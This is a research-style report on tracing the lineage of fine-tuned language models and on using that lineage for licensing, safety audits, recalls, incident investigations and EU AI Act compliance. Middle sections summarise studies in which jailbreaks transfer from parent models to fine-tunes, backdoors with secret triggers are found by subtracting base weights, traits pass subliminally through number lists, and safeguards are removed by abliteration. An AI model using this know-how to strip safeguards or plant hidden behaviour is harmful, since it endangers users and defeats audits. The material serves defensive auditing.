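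In the image models, the similarity score also fell with each generation. It peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated pairs mostly scored below 0.2. These gaps could help an investigator notice that someone has named a grandparent as the parent.

Shang and colleagues also offer a proof that only true descendants can pass the test. But the proof assumes that the difference between two unrelated models can't behave like the result of fine-tuning, which is most of what needs proving, so the measured error rates are more informative.

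### Tests that use probabilities or outputs

When the weights are private, an investigator may still be able to supply a question and an answer and obtain the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to infer a lineage tree.

Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it keep much of the gain. Ogawa and colleagues therefore compare models on examples from every task that someone might have used for fine-tuning. They score each model by its average log-likelihood, which is the average log of the probability it gives each token of the correct answer. Scores closer to zero mean better predictions.

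Suppose developers fine-tuned a root model on math to make model P, then fine-tuned P on translation to make model M.

| Model | Math | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| P | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| M | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

From P to M, only translation improves, by 0.6. From the root to M, both math and translation improve, which suggests that a generation is missing in between. From M to P, translation gets worse, so M is unlikely to be P's parent.

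To score a possible parent, take the largest gain and subtract the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is greater. As a parent of M, P scores 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and the root scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. M scores 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 as a parent of P. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each, starting from two Llama models and one Qwen model and using seven fine-tuning tasks.

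| Method | Correct parents, with the actual training examples | Correct parents, with similar but unused examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in likelihood, as above | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| A variant that compares sets of improved tasks | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Similarity of the models' most likely next tokens | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Naming the root as everyone's parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

An outside investigator will rarely have the training examples, so the last column is the more realistic one. In that column, the advantage over simply comparing next tokens is small. For trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, the main method found only 23.3% of the parents, fewer than naming the root every time would have found. The signal inherited from an ancestor is the first to weaken without the training examples. The method correctly detected an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases with those examples, but less than half the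 time with similar ones.

These tests also made the problem easier than it would be on a hub, because Ogawa and colleagues gave the method the root, a complete list of possible tasks and every model in the tree. If B's developer had deleted B, the method could not have placed it between A and C. When they had weights to compare, a simple distance measure found every link in every tree, but not which model in each pair was the parent. An investigator who can download both models should therefore start with the weights.

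Some tests need only a model's output. Ogawa and colleagues describe one that compares two models' next-token predictions, using models known to be unrelated as a baseline. Another builds a tree from similarities in generated text. Neither determines which model came first. They may still support a suspicion about a company's private model, since a company that downloaded Kimi K2.5 after its release is more likely to be the copier than the source, but they don't help sort hundreds of undated fine-tunes.

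### Guessing missing fields

All these tests would take a lot of computation to run on millions of models. Ajibode and colleagues, whose 2026 study of license changes appeared earlier, predict missing labels with much less computation by using the configuration file that comes with nearly every language model on Hugging Face. The file lists settings such as the number of layers, and software needs it to load the model.

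Sometimes the file contains the parent model's name. The file for the chatbot `bigjoedata/rockchatbot`, for example, has the entry `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`. The training software presumably left it there, so it can be present even when the uploader writes no model card, but anyone can edit it.

Ajibode and colleagues mainly use the names of the settings, not their values. Child models keep 98.2% of their parents' setting names, and the few changes are informative. For example, 99.1% of models that gain a tag for GPTQ, a method for making quantized copies, also gain a setting for the number of bits. The researchers use 323 selected setting names and 157 selected tags to train classifiers that predict five missing fields, including the license and how a developer made the model. They remove clues that directly state the answer.

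Using 317,133 language models, they predicted a model's architecture type with 97.7% accuracy and its task with 91.3%. They then filled in the blank license fields and rebuilt the chains of licenses from parent to child. The number of traceable chains more than doubled, to 131,356, and the number of distinct license sequences rose from 250 to 419. The share of those sequences containing a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

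The evidence that unlabeled models have about as many license problems as labeled ones is weak. The classifier is 74% accurate, so if its errors are independent, it would get both licenses right in only about 55% of pairs where it had to guess both. A wrong guess can make compatible licenses appear to conflict or hide a real conflict.

A more basic problem is that the classifier predicts the label an uploader would probably have chosen, and many uploaders choose the wrong one. Even a perfect prediction of "Apache-2.0" would not give anyone permission to use the model. Predicted fields are useful for deciding which models to check by hand, but a hub that displayed them as licenses would make its records less reliable.

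### Merges and distilled models

In the invented chain, C combines B with an unrelated model. A tree-recovery program, which allows each model one parent, would have to attach C to only one of them. If it attached C to the unrelated model, the resulting tree would not show that C and D descend from A.

In a small experiment with merges, Horwitz and colleagues averaged each pair of three base models, fine-tuned the results, and compared the weights with those of models descended from each base. They identified both parents every time, but the similarities to the two parents were very uneven. In one even mix, the similarity was 0.940 to one parent and 0.303 to the other, perhaps because the first had larger weights. The similarity to the unrelated third model was about zero, so the weaker parent was easy to pick out among three candidates, but it would be much harder to find among millions.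 Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges altogether.

Distillation is even harder to detect with tests that use weights, because a student model contains none of its teacher's weights. Shang and colleagues tried a workaround on image classifiers. They trained a copy of the suspected ancestor's architecture to imitate the student, then ran their usual test on this copy. The test recognized 76% of the students that had kept a fair amount of accuracy and 36% of the least accurate ones. Shang and colleagues call the 76% result almost perfect, although the test missed about one in four of those students. They did not report this experiment for language models.

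Behavioral tests can detect that a model learned from another model's outputs, but investigators may mistake this influence for descent. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, started from Llama or Qwen weights and learned their reasoning from R1's outputs. A weight test should identify Llama or Qwen as the parent, while a comparison of answers to hard problems might correctly detect R1's influence even though R1 is not the parent.

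A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter it in ways that weaken some of these tests, so failing to find a match is weak evidence that a model is original. Someone seeking credit can falsely claim that other models descend from theirs.

### Three thousand false matches

Even a test with very few errors produces many false matches when someone runs it on a whole hub. Suppose an investigator compares one suspect model with 3 million others, roughly the number on Hugging Face, and the test wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated pairs. The expected number of false matches is

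3,000,000 × 0.001 = 3,000.

If the suspect model has one parent and no other relatives on the hub, and the test always recognizes that parent, the investigator gets about 3,001 matches. Only one of them is the parent, even though the test correctly rejects about 99.9% of unrelated models. In practice, some of the other matches would be real relatives, such as siblings and quantized copies, but the investigator would still have to separate them from thousands of unrelated models.

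| Search | Unrelated models compared | False-positive rate | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hub | 3,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Whole hub, at the rates Shang and colleagues measured | 3,000,000 | 1% to 2% | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Only models with the same architecture (an assumed 10,000) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The test's false-positive rate would have to be below 1 in 3 million for the expected number of false matches across the whole hub to be less than one. No published experiment described here comes close to showing that. Zeng and colleagues found no false matches among 90 unrelated pairs, but a test with a true false-positive rate of 3.3% would still produce no false matches in 90 independent pairs about 5% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 unrelated pairs and finding no false matches.

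The same test is much more useful when the investigator already has reason to suspect a particular parent. Suppose other evidence gives a 10% chance that the suspect descends from model A, and the test recognizes 97% of true descendants. A match raises that probability to 99% if the test's false-positive rate is 0.1%, and to 84% if the rate is 2%. So anyone who presents a match as evidence should disclose how many models they compared. If HonestAGI had tried every popular model and reported only the one most similar to Pangu, a high score would be much weaker evidence than if it had suspected Qwen2.5-14B from the start.

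False matches are most likely among models with the same architecture, similar training data and similar methods, which are also the models a developer is most likely to be accused of copying. The unrelated models in a test's control group should therefore be as similar to the suspect model as possible. An error rate measured by comparing Llama with an image generator would be of little use in a dispute over whether one language model was derived from another of the same size.

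A second test helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Two weight fingerprints might both falsely match models that only share a training method. Knowledge of unpublished data is a different kind of evidence, which is why Llama 3-V's ability to read the bamboo slips was so damaging to its makers.

A developer who trained a model from scratch can respond to a match by publishing training logs and early checkpoints. If Huawei published a checkpoint from soon after Pangu's random initialization, outsiders could verify that the checkpoint had not yet learned much, then test whether the finished model descended from it.

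## Using lineage in safety audits and incident investigations

A proven link between two models helps a safety auditor only if something relevant to safety passes along it. There is fairly good evidence that models inherit flaws from their parents, so a fault in model A of the invented chain is a reason to check B, C and D. But the auditor can't rely on A's safety tests to clear the other three, because safeguards often don't survive.

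### Inherited abilities and flaws

Fine-tuned models resemble their parent models in ordinary ability. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used test results from up to 2,934 models on Hugging Face to predict how a model would do on questions it hadn't been tested on. Their simplest method averages the results of the model's close relatives on the same question. Adding lineage information to a more elaborate method raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. An auditor who can't test every derivative could use such predictions to decide which ones to test first.

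*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuned models also inherit their parents' weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are inputs worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models with safety training, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on each of five public datasets of general instructions, code or math. They used an automated search to look for jailbreaks on each parent, then tried the results on its fine-tuned versions. An attempt counted as a transfer only if it worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned model.

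With a standard search method, 9% to 40% of attempts transferred, depending on the parent. Tan and colleagues designed a method that also learns from other fine-tunes of the same parent, and with it 63% to 89% transferred. Ordinary safety tests would have missed the problem, because both parents and children refused nearly all the harmful requests when these were worded plainly.

A model's descent can affect which jailbreaks work on it. In one comparison, jailbreaks found on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, itself a Llama 2 fine-tune, worked on Llama 2 7B's children 40.2% of the time. The rate for children of the other seven models ranged from 0.6% to 21.8%. It was lowest for children of Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained separately despite the shared family name. Those children also resisted most other methods, so the contrast may exaggerate the role of descent. Still, an auditor who treated "Llama 2"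 as one lineage would have wrongly expected the 13B model's children to be as vulnerable as the 7B model's.

The pattern is weaker for the stronger method, whose jailbreaks often worked more than 60% of the time even on children of an unrelated model. They usually worked best on children of the model they came from, but in one case they worked better on an unrelated model's children. Descent from a flawed model therefore raises the chance that a derivative has the flaw, but an unrelated model may have it too.

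The weaknesses also persisted after the kind of change that D's maker made. Rounding the child models' weights to 4 bits left transfer rates at 57% to 82%, close to the rates at full precision. Further training on human preferences lowered the rates to between 54% and 76%. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the child models lightly, with one pass through each dataset, and report similar results when they varied the training settings. It is unclear whether the weaknesses would persist after training on the scale of Cursor's.

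### Finding a backdoor by subtraction

For flaws that come from the child's own training, the parent is a useful comparison. One such flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger activates. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests unless the prompt contains a particular string, which testers are unlikely to type by chance.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for what training changed instead of guessing the trigger. The method has four steps.

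1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, in two matrices per layer.
2. For each matrix of differences, find the 20 directions in which the layer's output changed most.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tune and record how closely its internal activity lines up with each direction.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range.

Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered outputs and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same analysis to the fine-tune's weights alone, without the base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

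An empty `base_model` field can therefore prevent an auditor from running a test that would have worked. A wrong entry may do less harm. If the maker of a backdoored fine-tune listed its grandparent as the base, subtracting the grandparent would leave two rounds of changes instead of one, but they would still include the backdoor. A merge like C would be harder to check, because subtracting B would leave traces of the unrelated model throughout the result.

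### Traits passed through lists of numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output, and a shared base seems to make this much easier. In the original experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, although nothing in its training data had mentioned them. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), it worked as long as the teacher and student shared a base model.

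The proposed explanation is that the two models start from the same weights, so training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers also moves it toward the teacher in other respects. This matters to auditors because a developer could fine-tune A on harmless-looking data from another of A's derivatives and give it a trait that no content filter would catch.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on adapter size and on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. In one test, a Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

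In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin. When both started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The gap was narrower for OLMo, another family of open models, at 9.6 points against 2.5.

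*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen. Qwen students trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers chose cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. A shared base therefore looks like a strong risk factor, though not a requirement.

Most of these experiments on subliminal learning concern harmless preferences, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites only one study in which a backdoor was transferred this way. I would not make subliminal learning a high priority for auditors yet, but it is a reason to record teacher models as well as parent models.

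### Why a parent's safety tests can't certify its children

Developers run safety tests on a particular set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that even if a model passed, its derivatives may not have, and that nobody is obliged to check them before use. It cites research in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing were enough to remove a model's safety training.

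Accidental losses are harder to predict. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used 15 public benchmarks to compare public derivatives from Hugging Face with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. The table gives each derivative's score minus the Instruct model's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the derivative is less safe.

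| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (before instruction training) | −17.5 | −34.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 |

Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points on harmful requests. That figure overstates the damage done by fine-tuning because it includes the model in the top row, which is the Instruct model's parent and never had the Instruct model's safety training. The average loss falls to 3.1 points when that model is excluded, and to 1.25 when Aegis-SFT-DPO is excluded as well.

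Aegis-SFT-DPO may also have been attributed to the wrong parent. Its scores are close to those of the untrained model in the top row, as one would expect if its developer had started from that model. In that case, the developer added too few safeguards rather than removing any. An auditor who had the wrong parent on record would mistakenly conclude that fine-tuning had removed safeguards.

The variation among derivatives matters more than their average. One derivative was safer than the Instruct model on both measures. Another, labeled "Abliterated", a term for editing a model's weights to suppress refusals, scored only 1.9 points lower than the Instruct model on harmful requests. A buyer could not have predicted these results from the parent's score or the derivative's name. The study's derivatives of a small Qwen model showed no average loss on harmful requests, but they refused more harmless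 ones.

These averages don't describe the Hub as a whole, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The models that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned themselves still refused plain harmful requests. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve, weaken or strengthen safeguards, and only testing the child model will show which.

Deliberate removal of safeguards is common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had intentionally removed safeguards. The number published each month rose from about 89 to 338 after someone released a tool that reduced the work to a single command. These totals are approximate because a language model classified the models and nobody measured its error rate.

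Lineage can help with repairs as well as tests. Han and Takahashi extracted one small patch from the Instruct model and loaded it onto each derivative without retraining. The average score on harmful requests rose by about 8.5 points, to above the Instruct model's own score. They don't claim that the patch resists an attacker who adapts to it, and it can't help if the person running the model wants the safeguards gone. But the maker of A could offer a single repair to everyone who had started from A, if it could find them.

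### Recalling model A

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in model A, and an auditor wants to list every descendant. The auditor looks up the models whose records list A as a parent, then repeats the search for each model found. The search reaches model D only if B's record lists A as a parent, C's lists B, and D's lists C.

If each uploader fills in the parent with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, the chance of reaching D is

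0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

The 60% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many models with an empty field have a parent. The result depends strongly on it.

| Chance that each link is on record | Auditor finds B | Finds C | Finds D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 72.9% |

Most members of a large family are far from its root, so the overall share found is closer to the right-hand column than the left. If A and each of its children and grandchildren had ten children, A would have 1,110 descendants. At 60% per link, the auditor would expect to find 6 children, 36 grandchildren and 216 great-grandchildren, for a total of 258 models (23% of the descendants).

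Real omissions aren't independent. If B's developer leaves the field blank, everything below B disappears from the search at once. But if C's developer had skipped a generation and entered A instead of B, the auditor would find C even with no record for B.

#### Adding inferred links

An auditor could fill some of the gaps by inferring parents from the models themselves. The main method of Ogawa and colleagues picked the right parent for 74% of models with the original training examples and 56% without them. If it did as well on the missing 40% of links, the share of links the auditor knew would rise to

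0.6 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.896, or 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.824.

The chance of tracing all three steps to D would then be about 72% or 56%, instead of 21.6%. The two higher figures are optimistic because the success rates behind them come from small, complete family trees without merges, and C is a merge.

Suppose model B was derived from A, and C from B. If a lineage method mistakenly attaches C to another of A's children, C still appears on the list of models that may have inherited a flaw from A. But if B's developer introduced the flaw, the same mistake removes C from the list, even though C may have the flaw. In that case, the auditor also needs to know which of A and B is the parent. Ogawa and colleagues point out that a flaw passes from parent to child and not back, so an auditor who knows only that A and B are related can't tell whether A is affected.

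The auditor could also skip the intermediate steps and compare every model's weights directly with A's. Suppose this test recognized 90% of A's descendants and wrongly matched 0.1% of other models. It would find about 767 of the 852 descendants that the declared records missed, bringing the total to 1,025 of 1,110 (92%). Across the whole hub, it would also return about 3,000 false matches, as in the earlier calculation, or roughly four for every descendant it added.

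In a recall, unlike in a dispute over copying, false matches mainly waste computer time, because the auditor can test each candidate for the flaw. The auditor has to run this test anyway, since a descendant may have lost the flaw in later training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the time needed to install one language model at ten minutes or more. At ten minutes each, one machine would take about four weeks to check 4,000 candidates and 57 years to check 3 million models. This time saving assumes that the hub, which already stores the weights, compares them. An outsider would have to download them all first.

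#### A search that used declared links

Lin and colleagues ran a search of this kind for uncensored models, which they define as models without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. They collected 17,104 language models, mostly by searching Hugging Face for relevant keywords, and built a network linking them to their declared parents and training datasets. They labeled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, then trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and their neighbors in the network.

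The links made up for gaps in the descriptions. For example, the card for `ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B` didn't mention safeguards, but it named a training dataset known to contain harmful content. The program was right on 98.9% of the labeled models, compared with 85.4% for a language model that read only each model's metadata and 74.2% for a keyword search. The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored, and all 84 that Lin and colleagues sampled were uncensored.

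The test was probably easier than real use, because Lin and colleagues chose labeled models whose pages or directory listings already made their status clear. The program's mistakes included models with neither a description nor a declared link, which are the ones an auditor would most need help with.

#### Copies beyond the list

Even a complete list of A's descendants on Hugging Face would not include every descendant. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models had spread to five other platforms. The list would also omit private services such as Composer 2.

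If Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, people can still download and use copies of it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each uncensored original, usually quantized copies under someone else's account. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies. For 6.3% of the models and datasets in the study, 10a Labs couldn't identify the base model, mostly because someone had repackaged a model under a custom name without recording its parent.

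"Recall" therefore overstates what A's developer can do. Unlike a carmaker, which can ask owners to bring their cars back, the developer can only warn the people it finds and offer them a repair.

### Three tasks after an incident

In a recall, the auditor works forward from a known flaw, whereas after an incident, an investigator works backward from the harm to establish which model someone used, which models it descends from, and which change in that lineage caused the harm.

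#### Identifying the model

Investigators have to identify the model before they can use its lineage, and the investigation can end there if they fail. If the police seize a computer with a model on it, they can compare the file's hash or the model's weights with those of known models. But if they have only a fraudulent email or an abusive image, they may have no way to tell which of thousands of models produced it.

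According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence of serious harm from open derivatives, but it concerns a class of tools and doesn't link any particular image to a particular model file.

#### Identifying its ancestors

An investigator who has the file can use the declared parents, the configuration file and comparisons of weights to trace its lineage. This works the same way as in a recall, except that only one path matters. The 21.6% applies in full because a single missing record between D and A breaks that path.

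#### Finding the change that caused the harm

The most direct approach is to try to reproduce the incident on every model in the chain, with the same prompt and settings. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the investigator should run each model many times. Suppose 1,000 runs per model gave these invented results.

| Model | Harmful answers in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B, fine-tuned from A | 400 |
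| C, a merge of B and an unrelated model | 550 |
| D, a quantized copy of C | 540 |

The largest increase comes from fine-tuning A. The merge adds another 150. The investigator would have to test the unrelated model separately to learn whether it was already harmful or became so only when combined with B. The difference between C and D is small enough that it could be chance. If B's developer had deleted B, the investigator would know only that something between A and C raised the number from 20 to 550.

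These differences don't measure shares of blame, because B's fine-tuning might have done little damage in a different merge, and the result may change with another prompt. If A also gave the harmful answer every time, no later change would be needed to explain the incident.

### Two cases

GPT-4chan, which produced a flood of message-board posts in 2022, has an unusually clear lineage for a model involved in a real incident. Its maker announced it and its parent was GPT-J, so both models are easy to identify. GPT-J had few safeguards to begin with, since Lin and colleagues count it as uncensored. Fine-tuning on the board's earlier posts plausibly explains the style of the new ones, though confirming that would require comparing GPT-4chan's answers with GPT-J's on the same prompts. Fine-tuning doesn't explain how the posts reached the board, which required a person to connect the model to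 a program that posted its output.

10a Labs describes a more recent case that is harder to attribute to a change in weights. One GitHub user maintains two hacking tools, one advertised as a malware generator, that both run on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. Dolphin is a family of uncensored models, and Mixtral is a base model from Mistral AI. 10a Labs does not link either tool to a particular attack, so this is deployment and not yet an incident.

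If an attack occurred, the first two tasks would be fairly easy, because the tools' developer names the model and the model's name points to its base. But 10a Labs attributes the malicious setup of such tools to their prompts, connected software and interface, not to further changes to the model. An investigator who looked only at lineage would trace the tool to Dolphin and then to Mixtral, not to the person who designed the tool for attacks. The model's name would not narrow the search much either, since 499 of the 1,643 applications in the study run on a Dolphin model.

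### Users, blame and the cost of tracking

Lineage connects a model file to other files and, at best, to the accounts that published them, which may not belong to the person who did the harm. If 1,000 people download a derivative and one of them commits fraud with it, all 1,000 copies have the same lineage, so it can't be used to identify that person. Investigators need other evidence for that, such as payment records, account data and seized devices.

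Finding the change that caused the harm also doesn't settle who is at fault. B's developer might have removed A's safeguards for security research and clearly warned about it on the model's page. D's developer might only have compressed a file. Blame depends on what each person knew, what they could have prevented, and their legal duties. A lineage record shows only what they made and what they made it from.

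The main objection to better records is that they could be used to watch hobbyists, because mapping a supply chain quickly turns into profiling the people in it. 10a Labs states that it did not try to identify anyone and used only public information, yet its table of the largest redistributors describes one as a student developer in Cyprus. Uncensored models were only a small part of that person's output. Many people have lawful reasons to publish or use such models. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous.

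A related worry is the burden on makers of derivatives, most of whom are volunteers. Among the makers of uncensored models, 61% had published only one. If uploading a quantized copy required an identity check or a safety test, many would stop, while people with bad intentions could use another platform or share files privately.

These objections are much weaker against recording models than against tracking people. The parent's name, its exact version and the type of change reveal almost nothing about the uploader, and the software that makes the derivative could record them automatically. The work also falls mostly on a few large operations. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, at least partly with automated systems. If those systems reliably passed on the parent's name, that would fill more gaps in the lineage record than pursuing hundreds of people who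 upload once.

Public lineage records can also help attackers. The attacker that Tan and colleagues studied needed to know which model a service descended from, and a published lineage supplies that information. A list of every model that shares A's flaw would help attackers for the same reason it helps auditors. But missing records hinder auditors much more, because an auditor has to find every vulnerable service, while an attacker needs only one and can try jailbreaks from a handful of popular families until something works. A reasonable compromise is to publish lineage but withhold the details of a newly found flaw until the makers of affected models have had time to respond.

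## Laws and standards that call for a lineage record

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires developers to document general-purpose AI models. Its duties fall on a model's "provider", the person or organization that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A provider can be based anywhere and can give the model away for free. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that when a developer uploads a model to a hub, the developer is the provider, not the hub.

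According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Developers typically use about 10²³ of them to train a model with one billion weights, so the definition covers most well-known base models.

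### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

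Suppose model A in the invented chain has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If B's developer fine-tunes all of A's weights on 100 million tokens, the same formula gives 4.8 × 10¹⁸, which is 1/50,000 of the amount that would make the developer a provider. A and B have the same number of weights, so that number cancels out. To become a provider, B's developer would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as A's developer did. That is more than 5 trillion tokens, far more than any hobbyist could afford.

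If B's developer can't find out or estimate A's training compute, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². For a model with systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

D's maker only rounded C's weights and so used no training compute. C is harder to classify because the Commission wants developers who estimate a merged model's cumulative compute to include the compute behind all the weights they combined. It is unclear from the guidelines whether C's maker, who trained nothing, has therefore "used" the unrelated model's compute to modify B. If so, someone could become a provider by merging models on a laptop in an afternoon.

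Compute is also a poor measure of changes in safety, because a few hundred training examples can remove a model's safeguards. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines leave it to a case-by-case assessment whether a change is significant, with the one-third figure as a presumption. On that reading, the Commission could treat a small but dangerous fine-tune as a new model. The Commission's FAQ suggests otherwise, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and names the compute test as the specific condition. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

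It is also unclear who is responsible for the changes made in a small fine-tune. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't make the changes, unless someone markets the modified model under their own name or trademark. Almost every derivative on Hugging Face appears under its maker's account name, so a broad reading of this exception would treat people who make small fine-tunes as providers, which the Commission means to avoid.

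Cursor's Composer 2 is a clearer case. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5, which puts Cursor at about nine times the threshold. Some of that compute may not count, because for models without systemic risk the Commission includes only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, and much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to practice attempts. But Cursor would still be over the threshold if only an eighth of its compute counted. If it offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is very probably the model's provider.

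### What providers have to write down

A provider's main documentation duties are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. For a modifier who becomes a provider, these duties cover only the modification, including any new training data.

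Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with a standard form. The form, reproduced in IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, has an entry called "Model dependencies". If a model modifies one or more general-purpose models already on the market, the provider lists their names there and, where necessary, their versions. Another entry is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash that identifies its exact files.

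Cursor's form for Composer 2 would therefore have to name Kimi K2.5. The act doesn't require providers to publish the form, but the summary of training data is public. The Commission's template for that summary has an entry for any models the provider modified, so a programmer who looked up Composer 2's summary should find Kimi's name there. Only regulators can see the form's authenticity evidence, although a company that builds on a model has just as much use for the model's hash.

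### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. It must also let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The Commission's examples settle whether some of the license families described earlier qualify.

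| License term | Example | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep copyright and license notices | MIT, Apache-2.0 | None |
| Release derivatives under the same terms | GPL | None |
| No commercial use | CC BY-NC | Lost |
| Separate license above a number of users | Llama | Lost |
| Narrow ban on uses that seriously endanger safety, security or fundamental rights | Perhaps some RAIL terms | None, if the ban is proportionate and objective |

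The last row is debatable. A ban on harassment like the one in the CreativeML license could well count as proportionate, but a general ban on giving medical advice would be harder to defend. Moonshot's requirement that large companies display Kimi's name is also borderline because the Commission accepts attribution rules but rejects license terms that require additional permission above a certain size.

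A provider can also lose the exemption through the way it distributes a model. The Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A provider that gated a model and kept downloaders' email addresses for marketing would therefore lose the exemption, even if it released the model under Apache-2.0.

The exemption means providers don't have to complete the documentation form, including its entry for parent models, because the Commission already considers open-source models transparent. But they must still publish a training-data summary. A company that becomes a provider by using enough compute to modify an open model therefore has to name the parent in that summary, even if it releases the result under Apache-2.0. It doesn't have to give regulators the form's fuller account of how it made the model, or evidence such as a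 hash.

In the invented chain, A's license contains use restrictions, so A's developer may have to complete the form. The developers of B and D almost certainly don't have to, and C's developer probably doesn't either. Even if everyone obeyed the law, the EU's records would contain A but none of its three descendants. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet its test, but expects the number to rise as modifiers use more compute.

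### Enforcement up to December 2026

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market by then, including most of the Llama and Gemma models discussed above, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

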